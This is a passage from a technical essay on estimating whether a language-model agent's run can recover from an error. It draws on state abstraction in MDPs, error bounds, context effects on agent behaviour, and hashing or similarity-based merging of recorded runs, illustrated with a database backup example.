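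For a particular agent, the difficulty arises again even with a single goal. The agent's next action depends on the text in its context, which in a short run is nearly the whole history. Creating the same files in a different order may therefore lead to a different next command, even though the disk ends up in the same condition.

### What merged situations must share

What an abstraction must preserve depends on whether the analyst wants a verdict or a prediction. A verdict is a judgement of whether the best policy in the chosen class has a chance of success above some threshold, while a prediction is the probability that the original agent succeeds. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarise their 2006 classification of abstractions into five types, ordered here from the strictest to the loosest.

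| What the abstraction preserves | Enough for a verdict on the best policy? | Enough to predict one agent's success? |
|---|---|---|
| The one-step model (transitions and rewards) | yes | if the agent acts alike in merged situations |
| Action values under every policy | yes | if the agent acts alike in merged situations |
| Action values under the best policy | yes | no |
| The best action and its value | yes | no |
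| The best action only | no | no |

Walsh and colleagues report that, with the four stricter types of abstraction, planning in the merged model yields an optimal policy for the original MDP, but that it can fail to do so if the abstraction preserves only the best action. The judgements in the table follow from what each type preserves. The model-preserving type, or bisimulation, is the most demanding because merged situations must have the same transition probabilities for every action, even those no sensible policy would take. For a verdict, merged situations only have to lie on the same side of the threshold, so an abstraction that preserves the best policy's value already preserves more than necessary.

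In the column example, s0 and s1 both have the value 1 under the best policy, so the verdict "recoverable" remains correct for both if they are merged. But the original agent succeeds with probability 0.71 from s0 and 0.43 from s1, so a single prediction of its success from the merged state would be wrong for at least one of them.

Preserving only the best action isn't enough to judge whether a run can still recover. In s2 all actions are equally useless, so restoring the backup counts as a best action in both s1 and s2. A policy-preserving abstraction may therefore merge the two states, although success is certain from s1 under the best policy and impossible from s2.

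Merging states can also lead to a wrong choice of action. In a counterexample by Hutter, action α gives a higher reward than action β in both of two states: 1/6 against 0 in the poor state and 1 against 1/2 in the rich one. But α always leads to the poor state, while β leads to each state half the time. Merging the two states and weighting each action's rewards by how often its policy visits them makes α worth 1/6 and β worth 1/4. β is therefore the better action in the merged model, although α is better in both original states when only the immediate reward counts. The same reversal occurs when later rewards count a little.

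There is less theory on predicting the success of one fixed policy. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) covers estimating a policy's value from another policy's data. It notes that researchers had hardly studied state abstraction for this purpose, despite an extensive literature on abstractions for learning policies. Allen and colleagues describe a version of bisimulation that compares situations under only one policy. It ignores distinctions that matter only for actions the agent never takes, but it has to change when the policy does. Changing a language-model agent's prompt, tools or model version could therefore invalidate an abstraction that worked before.

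### How large the error can be

Merged situations will rarely have exactly equal values, so the analyst needs to know how much a small difference matters. Hutter answers this without assuming that the merged process is Markov. He builds a small MDP by averaging the transition probabilities over all the histories that the abstraction merges, with arbitrary weights. Let d be the largest difference in the policy's true value between merged histories, and γ the discount factor. If the policy takes the same action throughout each merged group, the small MDP's values are off by at most

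d / (1 − γ).

To prove the bound, let D be the largest error in the small model's values. Looking one step ahead multiplies the error from later steps by γ, and averaging over merged histories adds at most d. Hence D ≤ γD + d, which rearranges to D ≤ d/(1 − γ).

If d is zero, the values are exactly right, even when the transitions are far from Markov. In one of Hutter's examples, four observations merge into two states. One observation in a merged pair leads to state 0 with probability 1/2, while the other never leads there. Both observations still have the same value, and the two-state model reproduces it.

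Similar bounds hold for the best policy. If the best achievable value of each action differs by at most d within every merged group, the error is again at most d / (1 − γ), and following the small model's recommendations achieves a value within 2d / (1 − γ)² of the best possible. If the merged histories have only the same best action and nearly the same best value in common, the error bound rises to 3d / (1 − γ)². Hutter leaves open whether the recommended policy is still close to optimal in that case.

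These results require γ < 1, but a reachability probability has no discount. With γ = 1, the inequality D ≤ D + d places no limit on D. The exact result can also fail. Suppose the agent always moves from situation a to b, and from b it succeeds or fails for good with equal probability. Both situations have the value 0.5, but merging them with all the weight on a produces a state that leads only to itself and has the value 0. Choosing a discount just below 1 does not help much, since γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01 give a bound of 1, which is useless for a probability.

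A step limit gives a better bound. If the state includes the number of remaining steps and never merges successful histories with unfinished ones, each step adds at most d to the error. With n steps left, the total error is at most n × d, or 0.3 for n = 30 and d = 0.01. The actual error may be much smaller than this worst case, but a verdict that depends on whether the probability is 0.05 or 0.10 still needs a smaller d.

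Hutter also derives an upper bound on the number of states needed that holds for every problem, however many histories there are. Such a bound can exist because a probability lies between 0 and 1, so grouping histories into bands of width 0.05 takes only 20 groups for a fixed agent. But the analyst can't assign a history to the right band without knowing its value, which is what they are trying to find. Hutter was unsure whether his results could help to design better algorithms.

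An approximate information state avoids this circularity by relying on one-step predictions. It is a compressed version of the history that predicts the next cost and the next compressed state nearly as well as the full history does. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) requires predictions from the compressed and full histories to differ by at most a fixed amount for every history and action. It uses this limit to bound both the error in the optimal value and the loss from following the approximate strategy. Its predictions are sets of possible outcomes, so the guarantee covers the worst case rather than how often runs succeed.

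The same reasoning works with probabilities. Suppose that, for any set of next states, the probability given the compressed state is always within e of the probability given the full history. If the state also includes the number of remaining steps and identifies success correctly, the success probability with n steps left is off by at most n × e. An analyst can check one-step predictions against recordings without knowing any values, but only on average, because each full history occurs once. It is unclear how well this would work for agent runs. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) describes its reinforcement-learning example as a toy problem and leaves realistic problems with large spaces to future research.

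Hutter's bound for a fixed policy assumes that the policy acts alike in all situations that are merged together. An analyst who only wants to predict the original agent's success can drop this assumption by treating the agent and its environment as a single process without choices. Merged situations must then have similar chances of success, but the agent may act differently in them. The analyst doesn't know those chances at the outset but can observe the agent's actions. If the agent acts differently in two merged situations, their chances of success may well differ too.

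## Checking whether the agent acts alike in like states

Once the analyst fixes a policy, an MDP should become a Markov chain, a process with transition probabilities but no choices. To find the probability of moving from s to s′, one averages over the actions the policy might take:

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a).

This requires the policy to depend only on the state. If the agent's choice depends on the history h, the formula contains π(a | h) instead, and the probability of moving to s′ can differ between two histories that both end in s. The combined process may then not be Markov even if the environment is.

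A language model reads its whole context, so an agent can act differently in two runs with identical files, for instance because one context contains three failed commands and the other none. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) note in *Belief-State Engine* that scratchpads and step-by-step reasoning do not change this, because the action still depends on the history.

In the column example, suppose the agent restores the backup with probability 0.6 on its first visit to s1, but with probability 0.3 on later visits, when its context records more than one failed migration. After the first restoration,

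V(s0) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 × V(s0),

so V(s0) ≈ 0.59. The agent's chance of success from s1 is then 0.6 × 0.59 ≈ 0.35 on the first visit and 0.3 × 0.59 ≈ 0.18 on any later one, although the database is in the same condition each time.

Differences between contexts are harmless if they only change the wording of a command and not its effect, because the transition probabilities stay the same. Context differences also don't affect a verdict on the best permitted policy, because an MDP has at least one best policy that depends only on the state.

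### Equal beliefs, different actions

An agent may have a good reason to act differently in two runs with identical files. In one run it may have listed the backups and in the other it may not have looked. A stricter comparison uses two histories that justify the same beliefs about the world. In a partially observable model, the belief is the probability of each possible state given the history:

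b(s) = P(S = s | h).

Chattopadhayay and Halder use a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and an agent that listens hears it at the correct door with probability 0.85. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left once should believe with probability 0.85 that it is there. So should an agent that has heard it on the left, then the right, then the left, because two of the reports cancel out. An optimal policy can treat these histories alike, but a language model receives two different texts.

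Chattopadhayay and Halder argue from such cases that language-model agents generally do not act on beliefs alone. Histories that lead to the same beliefs can differ in order, length, formatting and recorded reasoning. The model's probabilities depend on the text, so they will generally differ too, and so will the probabilities of the agent's actions.

The claim holds "in general" only under an assumption, because different texts can produce the same action probabilities and no theorem in the paper rules this out for real models. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that if the model is given only the belief, the sequence of beliefs and actions is a Markov chain. They also construct a policy that follows one rule after an even number of steps and another after an odd number. This construction proves that some policies act differently on equal beliefs, but it does not prove that language models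 do.

Their experiment also leaves open whether the agent acts alike in like states. They planned to compare 200 pairs of histories with equal beliefs in each environment, sampling the next action 32 times per history. For budget reasons they tested 24 pairs with five samples each, all from a simulated network attack, using the older model GPT-4o. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical action distributions and at most 0.693 on their scale. The median was 0.043 for an agent that read its own written summary of its beliefs, and 0 both for an agent that read only the latest observation and for one that received the calculated belief. They did not test an agent that reads its full history. Even for the agent that received the calculated belief, the upper quartile was 0.229. This may partly reflect noise from the small number of samples, or the number of remaining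 steps, which that agent's prompt apparently also included.

### Experiments on conversations and reasoning tasks

Experiments that change only the context give stronger evidence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this for conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. They tested five models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on 627 tasks, including function calls, programming, database queries and summaries. After each conversation, they replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again.

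Replacing replies with "Acknowledged" raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change was small because large gains and losses partly cancelled out. On tasks scored as pass or fail, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on function calls and fell by 0.133 on programming. The shorter context does not explain the improvement, because in a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" until each reply had its original length gave almost the same gain as using the word once (0.068 against 0.069).

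To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time and let the model regenerate the later ones, again with the user's messages fixed. They did this for 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. On average, replacing the reply improved the result at 31.5% of the positions in a conversation, worsened it at 10.8% and left it unchanged at 57.6%. In 48.4% of the 157 pass-or-fail conversations, a single replacement turned failure into success.

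The last figure probably overstates the effect of the context. These conversations had all failed, and some would presumably have succeeded if they had simply been rerun. Replacements could also be tried at several positions in each conversation, which gave more chances of a success. The researchers repeated 60 replacements that had shown large effects, running each one twice more. Only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times, even though the temperature was set to 0 to minimise random variation.

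In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour carries over from one reply to the next. They assigned each reply one of two states, depending on whether it showed a certain behaviour, such as refusing, making a factual error or agreeing with the user's opinion. They estimated a 2 × 2 transition matrix from 100 conversations per model and dataset, then computed its trace, the sum of the probabilities of staying in each state. If the previous reply has no influence, the two rows are equal and the trace is 1. The trace averaged 1.31 over six datasets and three open models, with values near 1.6 for refusals and just over 1.1 for factual errors.

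Part of that carry-over may come from the order of the questions. The researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, so a model that judged each one separately would still tend to refuse several harmful requests in a row. When they shuffled the topics, the carry-over faded. With Llama 3.1 8B, they also compared replies to the same question after different preceding states. The diagonal entries they report for this test give a trace between 1.03 and 1.20, so some influence remained, but much less than the main figures suggest. For the closed models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the trace ranged from 0.99 to 1.40 in the original design.

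Simhi and colleagues also found that replies two and three turns back still had a small influence after they accounted for more recent ones, so the two-state process is not quite Markov. Analysts who fit a chain to recorded runs can test statistically whether the Markov property holds.

Errors in the context can also cause new errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect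 after an error-free history, but they too did worse when the history contained errors.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain the difference.

Later work found that errors in the context can still lower a reasoning model's accuracy when they concern the problem it is solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks, with and without wrong drafts in the context. They told the models to check each draft before producing a new solution. The wrong drafts typically lowered accuracy by 10–20%, though the effect varied widely. On a set of competition problems from 2025, one wrong draft reduced the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 18.8% and that of GPT-5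 from 87.5% to 81.7%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on another set stayed at 99.4%.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of solutions to a number puzzle and found that attempts made after seeing a wrong draft resembled it more than fresh attempts did. An agent repairing its own mistake has to read what it did before, so this experiment may resemble its situation more than the running total does.

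### Evidence from tool-using agents

None of these experiments involved an agent acting on an outside environment. They show that a model's earlier text can change its later answers, but not how often this changes whether an agent run recovers. A researcher can replace a model's reply in a conversation and keep the user's messages, but replacing an agent's tool call would also change the files the agent is working on. A comparable experiment would therefore have to edit only the agent's reasoning or comments and leave its commands and their results unchanged.

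The evidence on tool-using agents is more observational. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that this pattern appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). An agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it, in which case a clean context would not help.

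*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites work in which web agents succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks were placed in a longer interaction history.

The necessary information was still in the context. These comparisons change both the length and the content of the history, so they cannot show which of the two matters.

Past errors can also accompany better recovery. In the desktop and web runs that Duan and colleagues annotated, agents that had repaired one error repaired 56.8% of later ones. The share was 76.0% for later errors of the same type and 47.5% for those of a different type. Agents may follow the earlier repair in their context as an example, or errors of the same type may have been easy to repair in those tasks.

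### A direct test with two histories

The analyst cannot tell from general findings whether context matters for a particular agent and task, but can test it by picking two histories that count as the same state under the chosen definition, restarting the agent many times from each, and comparing the success rates.

Each restart needs the right environment and the right context. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system that stores matching checkpoints of both and gives the resumed agent information from earlier attempts. For this test, the analyst should leave that information out, because it would change the context under study. Both sides of the comparison should have the same number of steps remaining.

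The number of restarts depends on how small a difference the analyst wants to detect. To distinguish success rates of 0.6 and 0.3 with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each side needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39

restarts, so about 40. Power of 80% means that the test would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small samples, needs nearly 50 per side. The two visits to s1 in the column example, with success rates of 0.35 and 0.18, would require about 95, and rates of 0.6 and 0.5 about 385.

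Finding no significant difference with 40 restarts per side is therefore weak evidence that the two histories are equivalent. If the agent succeeds 24 times on each side, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −0.21 to 0.21. The result also covers only one pair of histories, while the state may merge hundreds. It makes sense to test pairs that seem likely to differ, such as a context full of failed repairs and one without any. But an analyst who tests 20 pairs at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm if context never matters.

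The agent can also behave differently in two cases where it has the same chance of success. For example, it might restore the backup in one and rebuild the column from another table in the other. The state would then be good enough to predict success but not to estimate the transition probabilities.

If the success rates differ, the cause may be the context or some part of the environment that the state omits. The analyst can separate the two by running the agent with the first run's context in the second run's environment, and vice versa. If the higher success rate stays with the same context after the swap, the difference comes from how the agent reads its history. This test works only if each context correctly describes its new environment, since otherwise the agent may look for files that are not there.

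Sampling only the next action from each context is an easier first check because it requires no tool calls. A clear difference in the actions shows that the policy depends on more than the state, but that difference may not affect success. Matching actions are less informative because the two runs may diverge later.

### Remedies and their price

The most direct remedy is to include the context in the state. If the environment state and context together contain everything that affects the next step, the process is Markov again. But full contexts, like full histories, almost never recur. A compromise is to add only a few features of the context, such as the number of failed repairs. In the column example, it is enough to split s0 and s1 each into first and later visits. For a real agent, nobody knows in advance which features are enough, but the two-history test can reveal when an important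 one is missing.

Alternatively, one can give the agent less to read. Chattopadhayay and Halder's system calculates the belief with a separate program and shows the model only the result. In the tiger puzzle, GPT-4o succeeded in 38 of 40 games with the calculated belief, and in 32 of 40 with either the latest observation or its own written summary. In the network attack, the differences in reward were too uncertain to rank the three agents. The method needs a list of possible states and the probabilities of transitions and observations. An analyst of a real agent run usually lacks these.

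Keeping only the most recent turns doesn't require such a model. Sinha and colleagues found that shorter windows improved accuracy on the running total, where the model needs only the latest total from its past answers. An agent that learned the backup's location 50 steps ago may need much more of its history. A summary can preserve such facts but may lose the reasoning behind the agent's choices. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) distinguishes this problem from the difficulty of finding a fact in a long text. In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing earlier replies clearly hurt one model, DeepSeek V3.2, whose average score fell by 0.149.

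Shortening the context does not guarantee the Markov property, because two summaries of the same situation can still differ in wording or content. Cleaning up the context may also leave some of the damage. When Cheng and colleagues had models filter or rewrite wrong drafts, accuracy improved but did not fully return to its original level. Above all, changing the context changes the agent's policy, so the success rate after the change shows whether resetting the context would help, but not how likely the recorded agent was to recover.

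The analyst can also leave the agent unchanged and treat the result as an average over contexts. In the column example, the agent restores the backup on about 52% of its visits to s1. A chain with this average probability gives V(s0) ≈ 0.68, which is exactly the agent's chance of success at the start of a run. It also gives V(s1) ≈ 0.35, which is right for the first visit but twice the true value for later ones. Averages can therefore be adequate for comparing agents over many complete runs but misleading about a particular step of one run.

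A new model version, a changed system prompt or an update to the harness (also called a scaffold) changes the policy, so earlier success rates and two-history test results no longer apply. A proof that no permitted action can restore the data still holds unless the update adds tools or permissions. Chattopadhayay and Halder also warn that commercial providers sometimes update models without notice. An analyst should therefore record the model version and test date with every estimate, and repeat some of the old restarts before relying on an earlier estimate.

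## Merging states by hashing or similarity

State hashing computes a short key for each state and treats states with equal keys as the same. This connects runs that pass through the same state, so the outcome of one run is evidence about the chances of another. If a failed run passed through a state from which a different run succeeded, success was still possible from that state, provided the two states really were alike.

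### Building the graph

The analyst first canonicalises each recorded state, which means rewriting it to remove irrelevant differences. For the column task, the analyst could take the table's columns and rows and the list of backups, replace every timestamp with a fixed placeholder, sort the rows and the backups, and write the result as one text. A hash function turns the text into a key. States with equal keys become one node of a graph, even if they come from different runs, and each recorded action becomes an arrow from the node where the agent took it to the node it led to.

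The analyst then marks the nodes where a run passed the final check and searches backward along the arrows. The search finds all nodes one action away from success, then those two actions away, and so on, which gives the smallest number of recorded actions from each of these nodes to success. The nodes it never finds have no recorded path to success.

Even canonicalisation requires judgement. Timestamps rarely matter, but if a backup needed for recovery expires at midnight, removing timestamps merges a recoverable state with an unrecoverable one.

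The hash function itself causes few errors. Two different texts can have the same key (a collision), but with 64-bit keys and a million states, the chance of even one collision is about 3 in 100 million. Almost all wrong merges therefore come from information the analyst left out of the hashed text.

Collisions matter more in software model checking, which has used short keys for much longer. A model checker searches the states a program can reach for errors. The SPIN model checker uses a technique by Gerard Holzmann called bitstate hashing, which keeps a large table of bits instead of the states themselves. The checker hashes each state it reaches to a position in the table and sets the bit there. If the bit was already set, the checker treats the state as already visited and does not explore further from it. With 100 million states in a table of 8 billion bits (one gigabyte), about one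 new state in 80 would land on an occupied position. The search would skip that state and any states reachable only through it.

A hash collision in a model checker can hide an error in the program but can't produce a false one, because the checker follows real transitions from real states. Wrongly merging states from recorded runs can also create a path that no agent could follow, because the analyst joins pieces of different runs without executing the result.

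### Three runs of the column task

Suppose an analyst has three short recordings of the column task:

- In run A, the agent migrates carelessly and loses the column (s0 to s1), then deletes the backup (s1 to s2) and fails.
- In run B, the agent migrates carelessly and loses the column (s0 to s1), restores the backup (s1 to s0), and then fails because it has reached its step limit.
- In run C, the agent migrates carefully and succeeds with its first action.

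If the key contains the table's columns and the available backups, all three runs start at the same node, and runs A and B share s1. An action in run B leads from s1 to s0, and an action in run C leads from s0 to success. Together they form a two-action path from s1 to success, although no single run followed it, so run A was still recoverable after its first action. After run A's second action, the graph contains no path to success.

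If the key contains only the columns, s1 and s2 merge into "the column is missing", as in the earlier example. Run B's restore command then appears to be available in s2, which is a false recovery. The merge also hides the decisive error, because deleting the backup becomes an arrow from a node to itself and looks harmless.

Suppose instead that the key also contains the time when the agent listed the backups. Then no two states match, so run A's s1 leads only to its own s2. This over-splitting produces a false dead end. Even run A's starting state has no path to success, although run C succeeded from an identical database.

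| Content of the key | Path from s1 in run A | Path from s2 in run A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns and backups | 2 actions | none | none |
| Columns only | 2 actions | 2 actions | false recovery at s2 |
| Columns, backups and time of listing | none | none | false dead end at s1 |

A correct key does not help if there are too few recordings. Without run B, no recording would contain a restore command, so s1 would have no path to success under any of the three keys.

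### Keys in current agent systems

Several recent systems merge agent runs, mostly to train agents rather than to judge recoverability. A training run often ends with only a success or failure result, and merging runs can help show which individual actions were useful.

GiGPO, a training method from 2025, groups the actions that an agent took from the same "anchor state" in different runs and compares the rewards that followed. *STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this grouping in its own training method, with exact matching for structured observations and text similarity for free text. The grouping does not connect one state to the next, so an action's score depends only on how its own run ended. At s1 in the example, GiGPO would give deleting the backup and restoring it the same score, because runs A and B both failed.

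*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds directed edges between the merged states. It searches backward from successful endings and gives each node a potential of 0.9^d, where d is the number of actions to the nearest success. A node with no path to success gets 0. The reward for an action is the potential of the node it leads to minus the potential of the node where it starts. With the correct key, the example has potentials of 0.9 for s0, 0.81 for s1 and 0 for s2, so restoring the backup has a reward of 0.09 and deleting it has a reward of −0.81. In a comparison on household tasks that used the same keys and filtering for both methods, agents trained with RewardFlow succeeded 82.8% of the time, compared with 78.6% for agents trained with GiGPO.

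The content of RewardFlow's key depends on the environment.

| Environment | What identifies a state |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld | current observation, objects carried, changes such as cleaning or heating, objects already placed |
| WebShop | current page and the product options selected so far |
| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes | exact layout of the board |
| Questions that require a search engine | retrieved text, with similar texts merged |
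| Mathematics with Python | full history |

Most of the additions in the ALFWorld key prevent over-merging. For example, after an agent has cleaned an apple, the next observation may mention only that it is carrying an apple, not that the apple is clean. ALFWorld also answers ineffective commands with "Nothing happens", wherever the agent is. If this reply counted as a state, it would connect unrelated situations and create false shortcuts, so Feng and colleagues remove it. Without their preprocessing of states, the trained agent's success rate fell from 75.5% to 53.9%, and without the removal of invalid actions it fell to 60.2%. These figures measure the merges only indirectly, through the agent that learned from them, but they suggest that poorly designed keys considerably harm training.

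*Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trajectory-graph method that merges states in one of two ways. If the environment supplies fixed text for each state, the method merges states whose text has the same hash. Otherwise, it merges states whose text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) have a similarity above a chosen threshold. It then calculates each node's value by averaging over the actions recorded there, weighted by how often the agent took them. This value is closer to the agent's own chance of success than one based on the shortest path, but it depends on fitted transition probabilities as well as on the merges.

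The method gives the final state of every run a fixed value, 1 for success and 0 for failure, even if the run ended only because it reached its turn limit. An analyst who adopts this rule should give turn-limit endings separate nodes. Otherwise, the rule would fix s0 at 0 because run B reached its limit there, even though run C succeeded from s0.

*GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently a fixed agent acts, without training it or using the outcomes of its runs. Its key combines the environment's condition with a summary of what the agent has learned that the environment does not currently show. For the column task, such a key could separate an agent that has read where the backup is from one that has not. This helps predict what a particular agent will do, but it also reduces the number of matches.

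At each node, Ma and colleagues calculate the share of pairs of runs that took the same action. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five of ten runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs agreed, a share of 0.44. From the second countertop onward, all ten runs took the same actions. An analyst can use these shares to choose states for the two-history test, though low agreement may come from random sampling rather than a difference in context.

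Agreement between runs, averaged over a task, predicted success fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.811. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful task scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance.) But agreement is not evidence that runs can recover, because agents can make the same mistake every time. On WebShop, some tasks on which every run failed also had high agreement.

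### Where states recur

Merging helps more when runs often return to the same state. In the saltshaker task, the ten runs contained 60 actions and 70 visits to states, counting each run's final state. Ma and colleagues' key reduced these to 11 states and 14 arrows. All ten runs succeeded, so the graph contains no failures.

Feng and colleagues built graphs from eight runs per task. In ALFWorld, where a run could have up to 25 actions, the average graph had 28.8 nodes and 55.9 arrows. Eight full-length runs would include 208 state visits, so the agent must have returned to many states unless its runs were very short. Across ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, the average graph size ranged from 14.0 to 36.8 nodes.

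Eight runs probably leave much of an environment unrecorded. The average ALFWorld graph had 17.1 nodes with four runs per task and 22.9 with six. Each additional run added about three nodes, with no sign of levelling off. The agents were trained separately with different numbers of runs, so the comparison is rough.

The graph also depends on the agent's skill. During one training run on ALFWorld, the average number of nodes rose from 24.1 to 33.1 and then fell to 19.9, while the success rate rose from 4.1% to 44.5% and then 62.8%. An agent that solves tasks directly visits fewer states, so its recordings may contain few of the repairs needed after an unusual error.

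States recur in these environments because observations follow fixed templates and many routes lead to the same place. Different search queries in WebShop can lead to the same product page, and a detour in Sokoban can return to an earlier board. But raw text is often a poor key for matching states. On 128 ALFWorld runs, Feng and colleagues compared the rewards computed with raw text as the key to those computed with their handwritten key. Among actions with a nonzero reward under at least one key, the two rewards were equal for only 34%. When a program written by GPT-5.6 canonicalised the states instead, the figure was 78%.

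Feng and colleagues merge search results by similarity because the results vary with the wording of the query. For mathematics, their main variant uses the full history as the key, which produces the kind of tree described earlier, so a failed run can't rejoin a successful one. The graph-based rewards didn't consistently improve accuracy in mathematics. Average accuracy with them was higher on the MATH-500 benchmark (62.8%, compared with 62.3% without them) but lower on the 2025 AIME competition problems (2.5%, compared with 5.0%).

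A real command line or production database probably resembles the search and mathematics tasks more than Sokoban. Its output contains process IDs, running times and log entries that differ between runs, and its hidden state is much larger. The main experiments with these four systems cover household tasks, shopping, puzzles, search and simulated apps, so the recurrence observed in them may not carry over to real command lines or production databases.

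### Found paths and missing paths

Feng and colleagues prove that sound merging cannot make success look closer than it is. Their definition of soundness requires merged states to allow the same actions and have the same status (success, failure or unfinished). Each action must also have the same set of possible next nodes from every merged state. The probabilities of those next nodes may differ, so the condition is weaker than the one for the model-preserving abstraction described earlier.

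Let d(s) be the length of the shortest path from s to success in the recorded graph, and d*(s) the length of the shortest path in the environment. The result is

d(s) ≥ d*(s).

Every path in the recorded graph is also possible in the environment, even if its steps come from different runs. Each arrow records an action that led from one state in a node to the next node. Because merged states have the same possible next nodes, that action can lead to the next node from every state in the first node, so a single run can follow the whole path. The shortest recorded path therefore cannot be shorter than the shortest path in the environment, and the two lengths are equal once the recordings contain a shortest path and its successful ending.

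The columns-only key violates the condition because restoring the backup can lead to s0 from s1 but not from s2. The graph therefore gives s2 a distance of 2, although the true distance is infinite.

When the merging is sound, a recorded path proves that the state is not a dead end for the class of all permitted policies. If the path has no more actions than the run has steps left, success is also possible within the step limit. The path does not show how likely success is. Feng and colleagues give the example of a state whose only action succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails for good. Its potential is 0.9 whether p is 0.99 or 0.01. The original agent may also be unlikely to take the path, because run B's agent restored the backup with a different context from run A's.

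A missing path to success is much weaker evidence about whether a run can recover than a recorded path is. Feng and colleagues show a graph of three WebShop runs in which the agent was looking for a particular pair of loafers. Two runs bought the right pair. The third opened the page of a different pair, chose a colour and a size, and bought it. The graph has no path to success from any of the three product pages that this run visited, so their potential is 0. Yet all three pages had a "Back to Search" button, and just before the purchase the agent had used only four of the 15 actions allowed. It could presumably have gone back and bought the right pair in six more. The error was recoverable until the purchase, but none of the three runs included that recovery.

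Whether a transition is missing from the graph depends on how often it occurs. If it appears in a single run with probability p, it is absent from all of n independent runs with probability

(1 − p)^n.

With eight runs, a transition that occurs in one run out of ten is missing from the graph 43% of the time, and one that occurs in one run out of a hundred is missing 92% of the time. The analyst would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of recording the rarer transition. Transitions that the agent never makes will not appear however many runs there are. If every recorded run failed, no state in the graph has a path to success, so the analyst can't tell from the graph whether the task is hard or impossible.

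Giving these states a potential of 0 is reasonable in training. RewardFlow builds a new graph from fresh runs at every training step, so a path that is missing once may appear later. It also combines the graph-based rewards with the outcomes of whole runs. In one ALFWorld experiment, training with the graph-based rewards alone led to a success rate of 7.0%, with the outcomes alone to 59.4%, and with both to 75.5%. An analyst judging a single recorded run has no second signal to correct the verdict, and should therefore report "no recorded path" as unresolved and use "dead end" only for states where a separate argument rules out every permitted repair.

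### Choosing a similarity threshold

When exact keys almost never match, the analyst can merge states whose texts have a similarity above a chosen threshold. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the texts' embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Lowering the threshold merges more states, which makes false recoveries more likely and false dead ends less likely.

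Suppose the recordings of the column task contain three pairs of states with the following similarities. The numbers are invented.

| Pair | Should they merge? | Similarity | Threshold 0.98 | Threshold 0.96 | Threshold 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same state, different timestamp | yes | 0.99 | merged | merged | merged |
| s1 and s2, which differ in one line about the backup | no | 0.97 | separate | merged | merged |
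| Same state, backups listed in a different order | yes | 0.94 | separate | separate | merged |

A threshold of 0.98 splits one state in two, 0.92 merges a recoverable state with a dead end, and 0.96 does both. No threshold gets all three pairs right, because a single line about the backup changes the text less than reordering the list does, yet matters far more. Sorting the lists first would make the texts of the third pair nearly identical, so a threshold of 0.98 would then work. It therefore makes sense to canonicalise states before measuring similarity, and to compare critical facts, such as whether a backup exists, separately and exactly.

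Similarity also does not sort texts into natural groups, because a text can resemble two others that do not resemble each other. Feng and colleagues process observations in order and place each one in the first group whose starting observation has a similarity of at least 0.9 to it. For example, three embeddings in a plane at angles of 0, 20 and 40 degrees have a similarity of 0.94 between neighbours but only 0.77 between the outer two. If the embedding at 0 degrees comes first and the one at 20 degrees second, the third starts its own group. If the one at 20 degrees comes first, all three end up together. The same recordings can therefore lead to different verdicts depending on the order in which the analyst processes them. Qi and colleagues instead assign each state to its most similar group, which avoids some arbitrary choices, but the groups can still depend on which states came first.

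In the search tasks, the threshold hardly affected training. Feng and colleagues tried five thresholds from 0.80 to 1.00, and the trained agent's accuracy stayed between 43.8% and 45.0%, with no clear trend. Similarity merging may have contributed little to this result, since accuracy was 44.2% even at 1.00, where only observations with matching embeddings merge. The threshold may still matter for a verdict, because adding or removing a single merge can completely change the verdict on a particular step.

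### Looking for wrong merges

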